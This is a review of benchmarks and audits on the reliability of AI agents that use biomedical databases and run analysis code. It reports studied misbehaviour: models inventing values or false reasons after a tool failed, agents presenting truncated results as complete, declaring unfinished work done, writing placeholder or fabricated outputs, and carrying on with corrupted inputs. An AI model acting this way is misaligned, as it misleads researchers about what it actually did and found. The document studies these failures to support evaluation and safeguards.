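Nearly all of the shortfall in GPT-5.1's NCBI score of 15.5 comes from failed calls rather than ignorance of the databases. Only 16.6% of its NCBI calls succeeded, and those averaged about 93 (15.5/0.166), the same as Claude's successful calls (79.8/0.855).

The error analysis suggests that GPT-5.1 may have kept repeating the same mistake, which a single error message could have corrected. Its calls failed on 35.6% of all test questions, and on 34.9% of all questions the failed call contained an argument that the reference call did not. Claude's failures were more varied. Its calls had a wrong value on 8.2% of questions, a missing argument on 5.8% and an extra argument on 4.0%. One call can have several of these faults.

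Gao and colleagues illustrate missing arguments with an Ensembl query that omits the species and returns data for an unintended organism. But their percentages appear to cover only failed calls, so they would leave out this mistake whenever the call returned data. Such a call would count toward the success rate, and its similarity score might also be high, because records for the same gene in two species tend to be similar. A successful call guarantees little about the data it returns, since all of Claude's UniProt calls ran but only 1.1% returned exactly the reference data.

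Exact match is too strict, however. One test question asks which variants in a goat population show "strong linkage", meaning that animals tend to inherit them together. The reference call sets a minimum of 0.5 on one measure of linkage, while the trained Qwen model's call sets a minimum of 0.8 on another. Both are reasonable readings of "strong", but the model's call is marked wrong because it differs from the reference.

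### Whether the small model really beats Claude

The trained Qwen model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes it small enough to run on a good laptop. It scored 12 points higher than Claude on this test, but the test favours it.

Gao and colleagues had the language model write two questions for each call, then divided the question–call pairs at random. If both questions survived the filtering and one was in the test set, there was an 80% chance that the other, which had the same correct call, was in the training set. They don't describe any step to keep both questions in the same set.

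The trained model could also learn the conventions of the model that wrote the questions. The instructions for writing questions included an example that rephrased a linkage threshold of 0.8 as "strong linkage". On the goat question, the trained model turned "strong linkage" back into exactly 0.8. Claude had no way to learn that convention, but its call failed for a different reason, which was that it gave the species as "goat" when Ensembl expects "capra_hircus".

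A second test, in which every tool function was absent from the training data, is more informative:

| Model | Score | Success rate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.5 | 88.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 83.5 | 94.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on BioTool | 84.1 | 93.0% | 25.7% |

On the ordinary test, the small trained model beat GPT-5.1-Codex by 93.6 to 56.3. On functions it had not been trained on, its lead almost disappeared, and its calls failed slightly more often. The choice of questions may explain part of the change. NCBI has only five functions in BioTool, so the second test may contain few of the NCBI queries that GPT-5.1-Codex got wrong. Gao and colleagues did not run Claude on the second test, so the claim that the small model beats Claude is supported only for tools the small model was trained on.

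The commercial models in the comparison date from late 2025, and there seem to be no published BioTool scores for their successors.

Gao and colleagues also asked two annotators to compare GPT-5.1's answers with and without data fetched by the trained model. The annotators preferred the answers with data 75.3% of the time and those without 6.3% of the time. But the instructions for answering without data told GPT-5.1 to give its best plausible answer and avoid phrases like "I don't know". The comparison therefore shows that looking things up is better than guessing, but showing the value of the trained model would also have required a comparison with GPT-5.1 making its own calls.

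### What each repair fixes

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to fit a schema. At each step, software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the schema's rules, and the model chooses from the rest. The model therefore can't write an invented tool name or leave out a required argument. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, converted the published specifications of services such as Slack and Google Calendar into such rules. Illegal addresses and arguments fell to zero, and the number of fully correct calls rose by 143% or 209% on average, depending on how much of the call the model had to write.

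Constrained decoding helps less when models seldom break the format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that five small models followed the schema 79% to 93% of the time without constraints and 100% with them. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constrained decoding did not improve the accuracy of Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls.

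*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes tool calls that fitted the schema but were wrong because the model had left out optional arguments, as in the missing mouse example.

Constraints can hide errors. If the schema requires a gene symbol and the user hasn't named a gene, the model still has to fill the field. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that constraints do harm when they turn visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), allowing only real tool names raised one small model's rate of correct choices from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another test, the same restriction cut a smaller model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it made the model more likely to call a tool when none was suitable.

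Checking a finished call against the schema, as ToolUniverse does, is also useful because some databases ignore arguments they don't recognise. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) gave agents documentation for nine public databases with one filter name changed. The agents answered wrongly 89.8% of the time. When the harness rejected any argument missing from the database's published list, the error rate fell to 21.0%. This check doesn't cover filters written inside a search phrase, which is where NCBI expects the species.

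**Documentation in the prompt** helps a model find the right tool. Maninger and colleagues' software searched the specifications for the functions most relevant to each task and added their descriptions to the prompt. The number of correct calls rose by 113% when the model had to write the whole call, but fell by 3% when the model already had the right function. In the second case, the descriptions led it to fill in optional arguments the task didn't need. On tasks taken from real programs, documentation reduced invented arguments but hardly changed the number of correct calls.

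**Error messages and retries** work when the failure is visible. Ensembl responded to Claude's goat query with an error that it could not find a species called "goat", so an agent could look up the proper name and try again. BioTool scores a single call, so its success rates probably understate what an agent could do with a second attempt. But agents don't always retry. In *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, 30.3% of episodes with a hallucinated call never led to a retry. The rest took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to recover. The query that returns the human gene instead of the mouse gene produces no error, so the agent has no reason to retry.

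**Fine-tuning**, or training a model further on examples of correct calls, can teach conventions that the schema leaves out, such as when to specify a species. It reduced Qwen3 4B's failed calls on BioTool from 26.7% to 2.2%. A tenth of the training data, about 560 examples, produced roughly three quarters of the improvement in the model's score. That makes fine-tuning attractive for a laboratory that uses the same few databases every day, but Maninger and colleagues point out that the training can quickly become obsolete when databases change their interfaces.

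### Calls that agents never make

None of the validity checks can detect a call that an agent should have made but didn't. Jeong also recorded how often the agents in the OpenBioRQ audit answered without using any of their search tools:

| Model | 1,969 general questions | 525 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 20.8% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 19.6% | 22.1% |

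DeepSeek-V4 attempted nearly all the general questions, so when it used no tools it was mostly answering from memory. On the harder questions, the share it did not attempt was also 62.3%, which suggests it usually gave up.

Jeong then tested two models with and without tools on 657 difficult questions. The questions are unsolved, so graders used a checklist of facts to mention, uncertainties to admit and claims to avoid. GLM-5.1 passed on 26.6% of the questions with tools and 30.8% without. GPT-5.5 passed on 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage because the confidence intervals overlap.

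For GPT-5.5, that conclusion seems too strong. Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard test on these two percentages, treating the runs as independent, gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. On the hardest 423 questions, its lead with tools was smaller (59.6% against 55.6%) and could easily be due to chance.

GLM-5.1's result is harder to interpret because the 657 questions Jeong chose were all ones that GLM-5.1 and two other models had failed in an earlier run with tools. This selection probably makes GLM-5.1 look worse with tools than it would on a fresh set of questions. Jeong did not use GPT-5.5's results to select the questions, so its comparison is fairer, and it suggests a small benefit from tools.

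The grading may also favour answers from memory. The judge had only the answer and the record of tool calls, and did not look up the citations. GLM-5.1 scored slightly higher without tools even on the criteria that required real supporting evidence (19.3 against 17.1). The judge could have given the model credit for real PMIDs that belong to papers other than the ones cited.

Not using a tool isn't always a mistake. In MedCTA, 99.2% of runs made fewer calls than the reference solution, but the instructions for drafting those solutions required at least two calls per question. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7 when it answered directly from the images, almost twice its score of 31.5 as an agent. Several of the tools only describe images or read the text in them, which GPT-5.4 can do by itself. But it does need a tool to find the current classification of a genetic variant.

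## Tool calls that succeed but return incomplete or wrong data

An agent that queries the right database can still give a wrong answer if the reply is incomplete. Singh and colleagues count this as a silent failure, as opposed to an error the agent can see, when three conditions hold:

1. The call appears to succeed.
2. The returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise inadequate for the task.
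3. Nothing adequately warns the agent or the user of the limitation.

In their example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records". If the API had also returned the total and the agent had passed it on, the user would have known the list was incomplete.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how a model's answers change when a failed tool call carries an error status. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that only a tool could answer, then made every call return something unusable. When the tool's reply had an error status, the model never made up a value or gave a false reason for not answering. When the status was "ok", it did one or the other in 3.5% to 45.3% of cases, depending on the fault. The rate was highest when the placeholder "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, and lowest when the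 tool's reply broke off before the value.

Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The test used simulated tools and a model that is no longer current. The remedy also works only if the model can detect that something is wrong, and 1,000 well-formed records look fine even if the data are incomplete or wrong.

### The ToolUniverse audit

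In September 2026, Singh and colleagues published an audit of tools in ToolUniverse. They distinguished seven places where a failure can begin:

| Place | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Its records are vague or merge different things | ChIP-Atlas, on protein–DNA binding, files the phosphorylated form of SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| API, missing function | The website has a function that the API lacks | KEGG's tools for mapping data onto pathways |
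| API, partial function | The API omits some fields or filters | AMPSphere's website shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes, but its API does not |
| Wrapper, missing function | No wrapper uses a function of the API | AMPSphere's database-wide totals |
| Wrapper, partial function | The wrapper drops fields or options | Quality scores for microbial genomes in BV-BRC |
| Agent, unusable output | The agent cannot process the reply | None confirmed |
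| Agent, misreading | The agent misinterprets the reply | A ChIP-Atlas score of 500 read as a raw count |

The score in the last example is −10 log₁₀(*q*), where *q* is a measure of statistical significance, so 500 means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰.

None of the seven clearly covers the harness, which can also cut data after the wrapper returns it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes an agent outside biomedicine whose harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. The harness kept the beginning of each cut result and dropped the rest, so one field reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and another in only 4.7%.

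Singh and colleagues started with 63 databases and other resources from ToolUniverse. Gemini 3 Flash read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each one and listed suspected failures, such as a filter that the website had and the API lacked. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then carried out a query designed to trigger each suspected failure. The queries included no instruction to check whether the results were complete, because the researchers wanted to see how the agent behaved unprompted. Gemini 3 Flash judged the outcome. If the failure appeared on the first query, the agent ran four more queries for it. Otherwise, it ran two more.

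Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand, looking up the expected results on the databases' websites and repeating the calls. They confirmed 91 failures, attributing 52 to the API layer and 25 to wrappers.

### From a missing field to a false conclusion

The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) has more than 61,000 entries on the structures of molecules and cells, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. Suppose a researcher asks how many entries show ribosomes, and 3,000 do. The agent receives 1,000 valid records and may report that there are 1,000. A careful reader might suspect such a round number, but if the agent first filters the records by resolution, it could report a number like 137, which gives no sign that records are missing.

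The ClinicalTrials.gov website displays "No Results Posted" for a trial whose results are not on the registry. For such a trial, the ToolUniverse wrapper returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes, without that notice. An agent summarising a drug's trials could take the empty list to mean that the trial had found no effect.

In another ClinicalTrials.gov case, the agent itself caused the gap. It had to find studies with "FDAAA 801 violations", meaning breaches of a US law that requires many trials to post their results. It searched for the whole phrase instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and got no results. Anyone who saw only the empty result could conclude that there were no violations.

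CIViC collects evidence on what genetic variants in tumours mean for diagnosis and treatment. Its evidence items record findings from individual publications, while its assertions are conclusions drawn from the combined evidence. Singh and colleagues found that this distinction could be lost before the data reached the agent, so the agent might present one small study as the settled view on whether a drug works for patients with a particular variant. A search for a broad disease could also miss evidence filed under its subtypes, making a well-studied variant look unstudied.

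### Why 91 is not a prevalence rate

Of the 198 suspected failures reviewed, 91 (46%) were confirmed. This percentage is a poor guide to how often ordinary tool calls fail. A query designed to exceed a limit will exceed it, but a search on a rare disease may return only 12 records, far below the limit. Singh and colleagues also describe the 15 resources as randomly selected in one place and as chosen for their documented failures in another.

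Most of the failures were gaps in the data or the search functions, and not all of them would lead to a false answer. The researchers recorded only five cases of an agent misreading data and four of poor error handling or false reports of success.

The split between APIs and wrappers is less certain than the total. The paper's tables attribute EMDB's limit to the wrapper, but its discussion attributes it to the API. The paper also classes the missing notice on ClinicalTrials.gov as an API failure but describes it as the wrapper's behavior.

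Flash-Lite is a small model, and a stronger one might have tried a shorter search term after the empty result or recognised the ChIP-Atlas score. But even a stronger model could not have recovered fields that the API or wrapper never returned, so most of the failures would probably remain, though developers can fix them. The Zitnik Lab's ToolUniverse documentation page, *Clinicaltrials Gov Tools*, now lists a field that shows whether a trial has posted results, and warns that unposted results are "not a negative finding". The page is undated, so it is unclear whether the change was a response to the audit.

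### Wrong numbers from faulty hardware

A reply can also be complete but wrong. Some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, have faults that alter results without raising an error. One faulty GPU returned 405,613.25 for a calculation whose exact answer was 405,760.

In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method, BioAgent-DF, to test how such errors affect research agents. They saved a tool's output from faulty and healthy GPUs, gave each version to the same agent on healthy hardware and compared what it did. Unlike tests that give agents corrupted data, theirs kept the input files intact.

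In the first experiment, two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 4B, searched for papers and judged whether they supported a scientific claim. Yi and colleagues selected 27 pairs of a claim and a set of faulty search scores that changed the ten top-ranked papers, and ran each pair in eight batches. For seven of the 27 pairs, the agent cited different evidence in every batch but reached the same verdict.

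One claim was that reactive oxygen species, a group of damaging molecules, activate the protein FoxO3a when neurons die. With healthy scores, Gemma cited a sentence about these molecules and autophagy, a process by which cells recycle their parts. With faulty scores, it cited one about how the molecules help cells sense the size of microbes. It correctly labeled the claim as supported both times, but neither sentence supported it. Scoring only the verdict would have revealed neither the change in citation nor the lack of support.

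The effect was narrow. The seven combinations involved only two claims, and Yi and colleagues had picked cases in which the search results changed. In a separate set of 382 comparisons not selected this way, citations differed five times between faulty and healthy scores and eight times between two healthy runs.

The second experiment concerned hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. Drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so developers test for this early. A set of three neural networks predicted the risk for 2,009 compounds. Biomni, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had to use the predictions to choose the 402 highest-scoring compounds for measurement and, as a separate task, to decide whether each of the 2,009 needed a laboratory test or could advance without one.

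Yi and colleagues ran two tasks three times on each of 16 sets of faulty predictions, and the faults changed the outcome in 39 of the 96 runs. The agent had applied the rules correctly to the numbers it received, so a more capable model would not have helped. None of its reports identified a hardware fault. In one task, the list of 402 always contained 351 known blockers, so its overall quality looked the same. But in the other task, two known blockers advanced without a test.

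Correcting the predictions before the agent read them prevented every error. Once the agent had read the faulty predictions and prepared its decision, replacing the file repaired none of the 39 errors, presumably because the agent's notes, variables and derived files still held the old numbers. Yi and colleagues repaired all 39 by restoring the agent to its state before it had read the file and supplying scores recomputed on healthy hardware.

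These 39 are three repeats of 13 distinct cases, all from one set of compounds and one prediction model. No more than three compounds changed places on the list in any case, and most were already close to the cut-off, though one fell from a predicted probability of 0.880 to 0.584. The GPUs were known to be faulty, so the experiment doesn't measure how often working laboratories have this problem.

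### Counts and completeness flags

The simplest defence against a truncated result is to include the total number of matching records in the tool's output. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested this on an assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, although 4,772 documents matched. Across eight such cases and three recent models, 62% of answers presented the partial results as complete. When the output included the true total and a warning that the list was incomplete, no answers made this error. The revised output also included instructions on how to use the results, so the total alone may not explain all of the improvement.

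A total also shows how little a partial list can establish. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, works this out for a query that matches *n* records but returns only *d* of them. If *k* of the returned records meet some further condition, the true number *K* that meet it satisfies

*k* ≤ *K* ≤ *k* + (*n* − *d*).

If 10,000 records match and 120 of the first 1,000 concern children, then between 120 and 9,120 of the matches concern children. Without the total number of matches, the upper limit can't be calculated.

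Some APIs give the total number of matches only on request. The trial data connector documented in Microsoft's *Clinical Trials (Independent Publisher) (Preview)* has an option to count all matches, but it returns the count only with the first page of results. Some APIs also limit how many matches an agent can retrieve. According to NLM's *Updates to PMC's ESearch and EPost E-utilities APIs Coming in Early February* (2026), ESearch can retrieve only the first 10,000 matches in PubMed Central since February 2026. NCBI (2022) had already announced the same limit for PubMed. An agent that needs more has to split its search, for example by year.

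Tools should also explain empty results. ToolUniverse's search for trials by treatment looks for an exact phrase, so "donor derived cell therapy" matches no trials, although a looser search for the same words finds 251. The tool now returns the query it actually ran and, when nothing matches, the number of trials a looser search would find.

Agents can ignore all this information. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites a study in which agents rarely requested the rest of an overlong reply. Zhang therefore argues that software should enforce such conditions. For example, a harness could block the phrase "all trials" until the agent has fetched every page.

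Enforcement matters even more for identifiers. Jeffries's archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and agents gave the document number when users asked for the number of a page scan. Labelling the document numbers reduced the error rate only from 100% to 94%. PubMed and NCBI's gene database also use plain numbers as identifiers, so a harness should check which kind a tool expects.

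### Version and provenance records

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) recommends that it include the source database, its version, the download time, every later transformation and the supporting evidence. Many published collections of linked biomedical data record only part of this. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap in InterPro, a database of protein families, whose API doesn't return the version of the analysis software that produced its matches.

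The February update to PubMed Central's ESearch brought its results into line with the website's. The old request URLs continued to work, so the same request could return different papers before and after the change.

Zhang points out that a saved answer can also depend on the absence of a record. If an agent reports that no laboratory classifies a variant as pathogenic, a new ClinVar submission that classifies it that way makes the answer wrong, even though none of the records the agent read has changed. Software that checks only those records for changes would miss this, so it needs to save the query and run it again.

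Provenance can't show whether a value was right in the first place. Yi and colleagues note that even a complete record can preserve a wrong number.

### Known-answer queries and second sources

A known-answer query tests a tool with a question whose correct result is already known. It can detect a fault only if it uses the part of the tool that fails. One tool in Jeffries's archive searched only the first million characters of a document, but when it found nothing, it reported that it had searched the full text. A tester could have exposed this by searching for a word that first appeared at character 1,000,072, but not for one on the first page. Likewise, one class of faulty GPU in Yi and colleagues' study failed more often on large calculations than on short test ones. For a biomedical database, useful test queries would include a search with more matches than any likely result limit and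 a lookup of a trial known to have no posted results.

For numerical tools, software can check the real calculation instead of a test calculation. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices (tables of numbers), and the row and column totals of each product can be calculated separately. Yi and colleagues compared these totals with those of the actual product and caught all 16 faulty sets of predictions in an earlier series, with no false alarms in eight healthy runs. Checking only that each prediction was a valid probability caught none of the faulty sets. On a healthy GPU, comparing the totals increased the calculation time from 0.47 to 0.59 seconds, while running everything twice took 0.88 seconds.

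A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's fault. Two wrappers that call the same API have the same limit, and a second database may have copied its records from the first. The same applies to an LLM judge given only the information the agent had. In Jeffries's test, three models accepted every false claim that a partial list was complete, but rejected all of those claims once the tool output included the true total.

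The judges' instructions also matter. In a follow-up with 46 false answers, Jeffries gave the judges the missing facts. They still accepted 61% of the answers when asked whether each was supported, but none when asked whether each was correct.

Two reliable sources can also disagree. ClinVar may still list a variant as pathogenic after a newer study has reclassified it as likely benign. An agent that finds both classifications should report them with their dates.

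## Whether analysis code gives the right result

An agent can retrieve complete and correct data and still analyse them wrongly. Its analysis can succeed at four levels:

1. The code runs to the end.
2. The output has the required form, with the right files, columns and units.
3. The values match a reference, such as a published table.
4. The method suits the question.

Suppose a laboratory measures gene activity in three tumours treated with a drug and three untreated ones. It asks an agent for a differential-expression table, which shows how much each gene's activity differs between the two groups, with a p-value for each difference. The agent's script may run without an error but give the columns the wrong names, so the laboratory's plotting program can't read the table.

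The table may also have the right form but wrong values because the agent swapped the "treated" and "untreated" labels. Every gene that the drug made more active then appears less active, with the same p-value. If each group has three samples and the agent swaps the labels of only one treated and one untreated sample, the average differences shrink to a third of their true size, which is harder to notice than a complete reversal.

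Even a table that matches the published one exactly may not answer the laboratory's question. If the drug kills tumour cells, the treated samples contain fewer of them, and genes typical of tumour cells look less active even if the surviving cells haven't changed. To measure the drug's effect on the surviving cells, the laboratory needs a method that accounts for the mix of cells in each sample.

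### Rebuilding 20 studies from raw data

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 published studies. The researchers work at Edison Scientific, the company that built Kosmos. For each study, the agent received the research objective, the raw data (67 GB on average), instructions on which methods to use and a list of files to produce. It had up to 24 hours. A language model screened the agent's requests for web access and blocked any that could reveal the answers, such as requests for the original paper.

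The 20 tasks required 138 artefacts in total, including tables of gene activity and lists of affected biological pathways. A task's score is the share of its artefacts that come close enough to the published versions, and a model's score is the average over the 20 tasks. GPT 5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.48. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.46, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored zero. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

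Newer models have done only slightly better. On Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) leaderboard, whose latest entry dates from 16 October, Gemini 4 Argon is first with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (0.515), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.502) and GPT-6 Astra (0.492). Each task is worth 0.05 of the total, so Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT 5.6 Sol by less than one task.

### How close a match has to be

Software compares each artefact with the published version, using up to four measures and multiplying the results. For a table of gene activity, it first checks whether the agent has the right genes and the right samples. Each of these gets an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every missing or extra entry. It then compares the numbers using Lin's concordance coefficient:

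concordance = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²),

where *x* are the published values and *y* the agent's. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this penalises values that are consistently too high or too low. If every value is too high by one standard deviation, the correlation is still 1, but the concordance is only 0.67.

Multiplying the measures makes the test strict. An artefact needs a score of 0.80 to pass, so 0.93 on each of the three measures is just enough, while 0.90 on each gives 0.73 and fails.

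The choice of measure also determines which mistakes the test can detect. Swapped labels reverse the sign of every difference, which gives a concordance close to −1. But if the artefact is a plain list of the genes that changed, the software compares only their names, which are the same when the labels are swapped.

To set the 0.80 threshold, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 artefacts from 1 to 5 by how well each preserved the biological meaning of the published version. A rating of 4 meant that the differences were real but didn't change the main interpretation. The threshold is the average score of the artefacts rated 4 or 5.

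The expert ratings and the computed scores agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.76), but an average is an odd choice for a pass mark because some of the artefacts that the experts accepted must have scored below it, unless they all scored the same. The test therefore probably fails some artefacts that a biologist would accept. All 25 artefacts came from one model, GLM 5.2, whose typical mistakes may differ from those of other models.

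### Large datasets and long chains of steps

Scores were much lower on the largest datasets. The models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that longer analyses give early errors more time to accumulate. The time limit and the machine's 128 GB of memory may also have contributed. Subject matter is another possible cause, because the models did worst in neuroscience and cell biology. Twenty tasks are too few to separate these effects.

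The effect of long chains of steps is less clear. Artefacts one or two steps from the raw data passed 36% of the time, compared with 24% for those three or more steps away. But the pass rate rose from 30% after one step to 44% after two.

The second step did better than the first, which could not happen if errors simply accumulated. This is possibly because the two steps produce different kinds of artefacts. A first step often produces a large table of counts, in which many small deviations can add up to a failure. The next step may reduce that table to the genes that clearly differ, and small deviations in the counts may not change which genes those are.

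### How the runs failed

GPT-5.5, acting as an LLM judge, reviewed every run and could assign any of ten failure types. The table groups these types by the level at which they would normally appear.

| Level | Failure type | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Environment setup failure | Could not get the necessary software or reference files to work |
| Running | Premature termination | Stopped before writing every required file |
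| Running | Repetitive retry loop | Repeated a failing command without working out why it failed |
| Running | Inefficient analysis | Wasted the available time |
| Form | Output format violation | Used the wrong file name, columns, data types or units |
| Values | Input misinterpretation | Misread the data or confused the samples |
| Values | Incomplete data | Analysed fewer samples or features than required |
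| Values | Wrong method substitution | Used a different method from the one in the instructions |
| Values | Method misconfigured | Used the right method with the wrong settings |
| Values | Synthetic or placeholder output | Wrote invented, dummy or empty values |

None of the ten covers a method that doesn't suit the question. "Wrong method" here means the agent didn't follow its instructions, even if its choice was scientifically sound.

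Early stopping was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs. The agent ran out of time or turns, or declared the work finished when it wasn't. Retry loops were 2.2 times as common in the lowest quarter. Of the 65 best runs, one stopped early and none got stuck in a loop. Wrong settings were less common among the worst runs, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before its settings matter.

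Models with more failure tags had lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.92. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge, GPT-5.5, was given the grades when it assigned the tags and may have checked low-scoring runs more closely for faults. A missing file also scores zero automatically, so early stopping is bound to correlate with low scores. GPT-5.5 was also one of the 13 models, and Koch and colleagues don't report checking its tags against a human reviewer's.

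### Placeholder data

Placeholder data are values that an agent writes to fill a file when it has not calculated the real ones. Programmers legitimately use them to test the rest of a program, but they become dangerous when they remain in the final output of an analysis. For example, an agent that can't install the software for a pathway analysis might write a table that has the right columns but takes its p-values from a simple formula. Checks that the code runs and that the file has the required form would both pass.

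In BixBench3, placeholder output was more common among the lowest-scoring runs. Comparing the output with published values usually reveals placeholders in the benchmark, but a laboratory analysing new data has no published values to check against.

The agents also had to write a methods file disclosing any skipped steps, failed commands and substitutions. A disclosed placeholder does much less harm than a concealed one, but the judge's tag covers both, so the results don't show how often agents concealed them. A methods file can also differ from the code it describes.

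One way to detect placeholders is to look for the intermediate files that a real analysis would have produced first. If there are p-values but no table of counts from which to calculate them, the agent probably made up the p-values. The language model that graded agents on *BioAgent Bench*, a test of standard analyses, had instructions to check for this. But it received only the names of the intermediate files, so an agent that also invented those files could have passed.

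### A formatting error in a strong model

Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh in BixBench3, with a score of 0.41, largely because it did not follow the required file formats on three tasks. In a study of plant immunity, for example, it replaced column names such as "col0_tpm" with labels such as "Col-0", so the software treated the required columns as missing.

Without those three tasks, Opus 5 would have come second with 0.455, behind GPT 5.6 Sol with 0.458. The averages on the three tasks work out to about 0.13 for Opus 5 and 0.60 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Dropping the tasks on which one model did badly favours that model, but the comparison shows that Opus 5's low rank had little to do with its ability to analyse data. A researcher could have renamed the columns in a minute, but in an automated pipeline the next program would have failed, as the grading software did.

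### Corrupted inputs and decoy files

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents on ten common analyses, such as finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family and identifying viruses in a sick dolphin's faeces. Each analysis had to take less than four hours and fit in 48 GB of memory, which ruled out most work on large genomes.

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best model with public weights, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%. These figures are much higher than the BixBench3 scores, but they mainly measure completion. The grader, GPT-5.1, estimated how many steps each analysis needed and how many the agent had finished. It was instructed to put completion before correctness, so a completion rate of 100% is little evidence that the values are right.

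Fa and colleagues then damaged some of the input files to see whether an agent, apparently running on GPT-5.2, would notice. It noticed in seven of the ten tasks but carried on anyway in four of those, in some cases by downloading replacement data or trying another analysis. It stopped before analysing the bad data in only two, and in one of these the files were unusable.

The three cases it missed are more worrying. In the cystic fibrosis task, the researchers had scrambled the sample information so that it contradicted the instructions. The agent continued and produced wrong results, much as it would with swapped labels. A file with scrambled labels still opens normally, so it doesn't cause the error that an unreadable file usually would.

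The researchers also added decoy files that the agent should have ignored, but it used them in two of the ten tasks. In one, it selected every file with a certain ending and so included the genome of an organism that didn't belong in the comparison. In the other, it looked up bacteria in a database of viruses.

A third test added 800 to 1,900 words of relevant but unnecessary background to the instructions. Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average. It fell by 100 points in three tasks but rose by 75 in another, which is hard to explain except by chance. Each of these tests used a single run per task, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often the failures occur.

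### What a match with a published result can prove

A match shows only that the agent obtained the same result as the original researchers, who may have been wrong. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that any errors in their 20 source papers carry over into the test, and they cite 16 of those papers as preprints.

Even replicated results can change. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of a genetic variant that seemed to predict how well patients respond to metformin, a diabetes drug. The finding held in two groups of patients in 2011, but a 2012 study of people at risk of diabetes found no effect. An analysis of five groups then concluded that the effect was real but smaller. An agent that exactly reproduced the 2011 figure would have been marked correct, even though that figure was too high.

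A mismatch with the answer key is just as ambiguous, because the key or the question may be at fault. The first version of BixBench (2025) asked short questions about biological datasets, and agents answered about 21% correctly in the original paper. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) examined the wrong answers and found that some of the faults were in the answer key. In some cases, the reference analysis had run DESeq2, a standard program for differential expression, on already normalised data, although the program expects raw counts. Other questions were ambiguous, for instance about whether "benign" variants included "likely benign" ones.

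Phylo corrected or removed faulty questions to make a set of 50, and every agent scored much higher on it. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 65.3%, and Phylo's own product, Biomni Lab, rose from 52.2% to 88.7%. Part of the rise may reflect which questions remained. The agents also made some real errors, such as confusing genes that had become more active with those that had become less active.

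A test can also fail an agent for using a valid alternative method. Li and Ho (2026) point out in *GeneBench-Pro* that at each step an agent may make a sound choice that the test's author did not consider. The chance of this happening at least once grows with the length of the analysis, so even an agent that makes no mistakes could often fail the test.

BixBench3 avoids much of this by telling the agent which tools, settings and filters to use. But the agents still had to choose any settings that the instructions didn't specify, so some of the failures in long chains may be reasonable choices that the original researchers didn't make. Because the instructions prescribe the method, the test also doesn't measure whether an agent would have chosen a suitable one.

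### Tests that leave the method open

GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI published in June 2026, tests whether an agent can choose a suitable analysis method. Its 129 problems use simulated data, so the correct answer doesn't depend on a published analysis. The agent receives messy files and a quantity to estimate, with no instructions on method. Li and Ho checked that reasonable differences in cut-offs still lead to an accepted answer, and that plausible mistakes lead to a rejected one.

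In one problem, the agent has to estimate the risk that a couple will conceive a child with an inherited disease after one partner tests negative as a carrier. It must exclude signals that only resemble the disease-causing deletion, work out how often the test misses carriers of a particular ancestry, and estimate how common carriers are among all potential partners. An agent that uses data only from tested partners can do every calculation correctly and still get the wrong risk, because tested partners are not typical of all potential partners.

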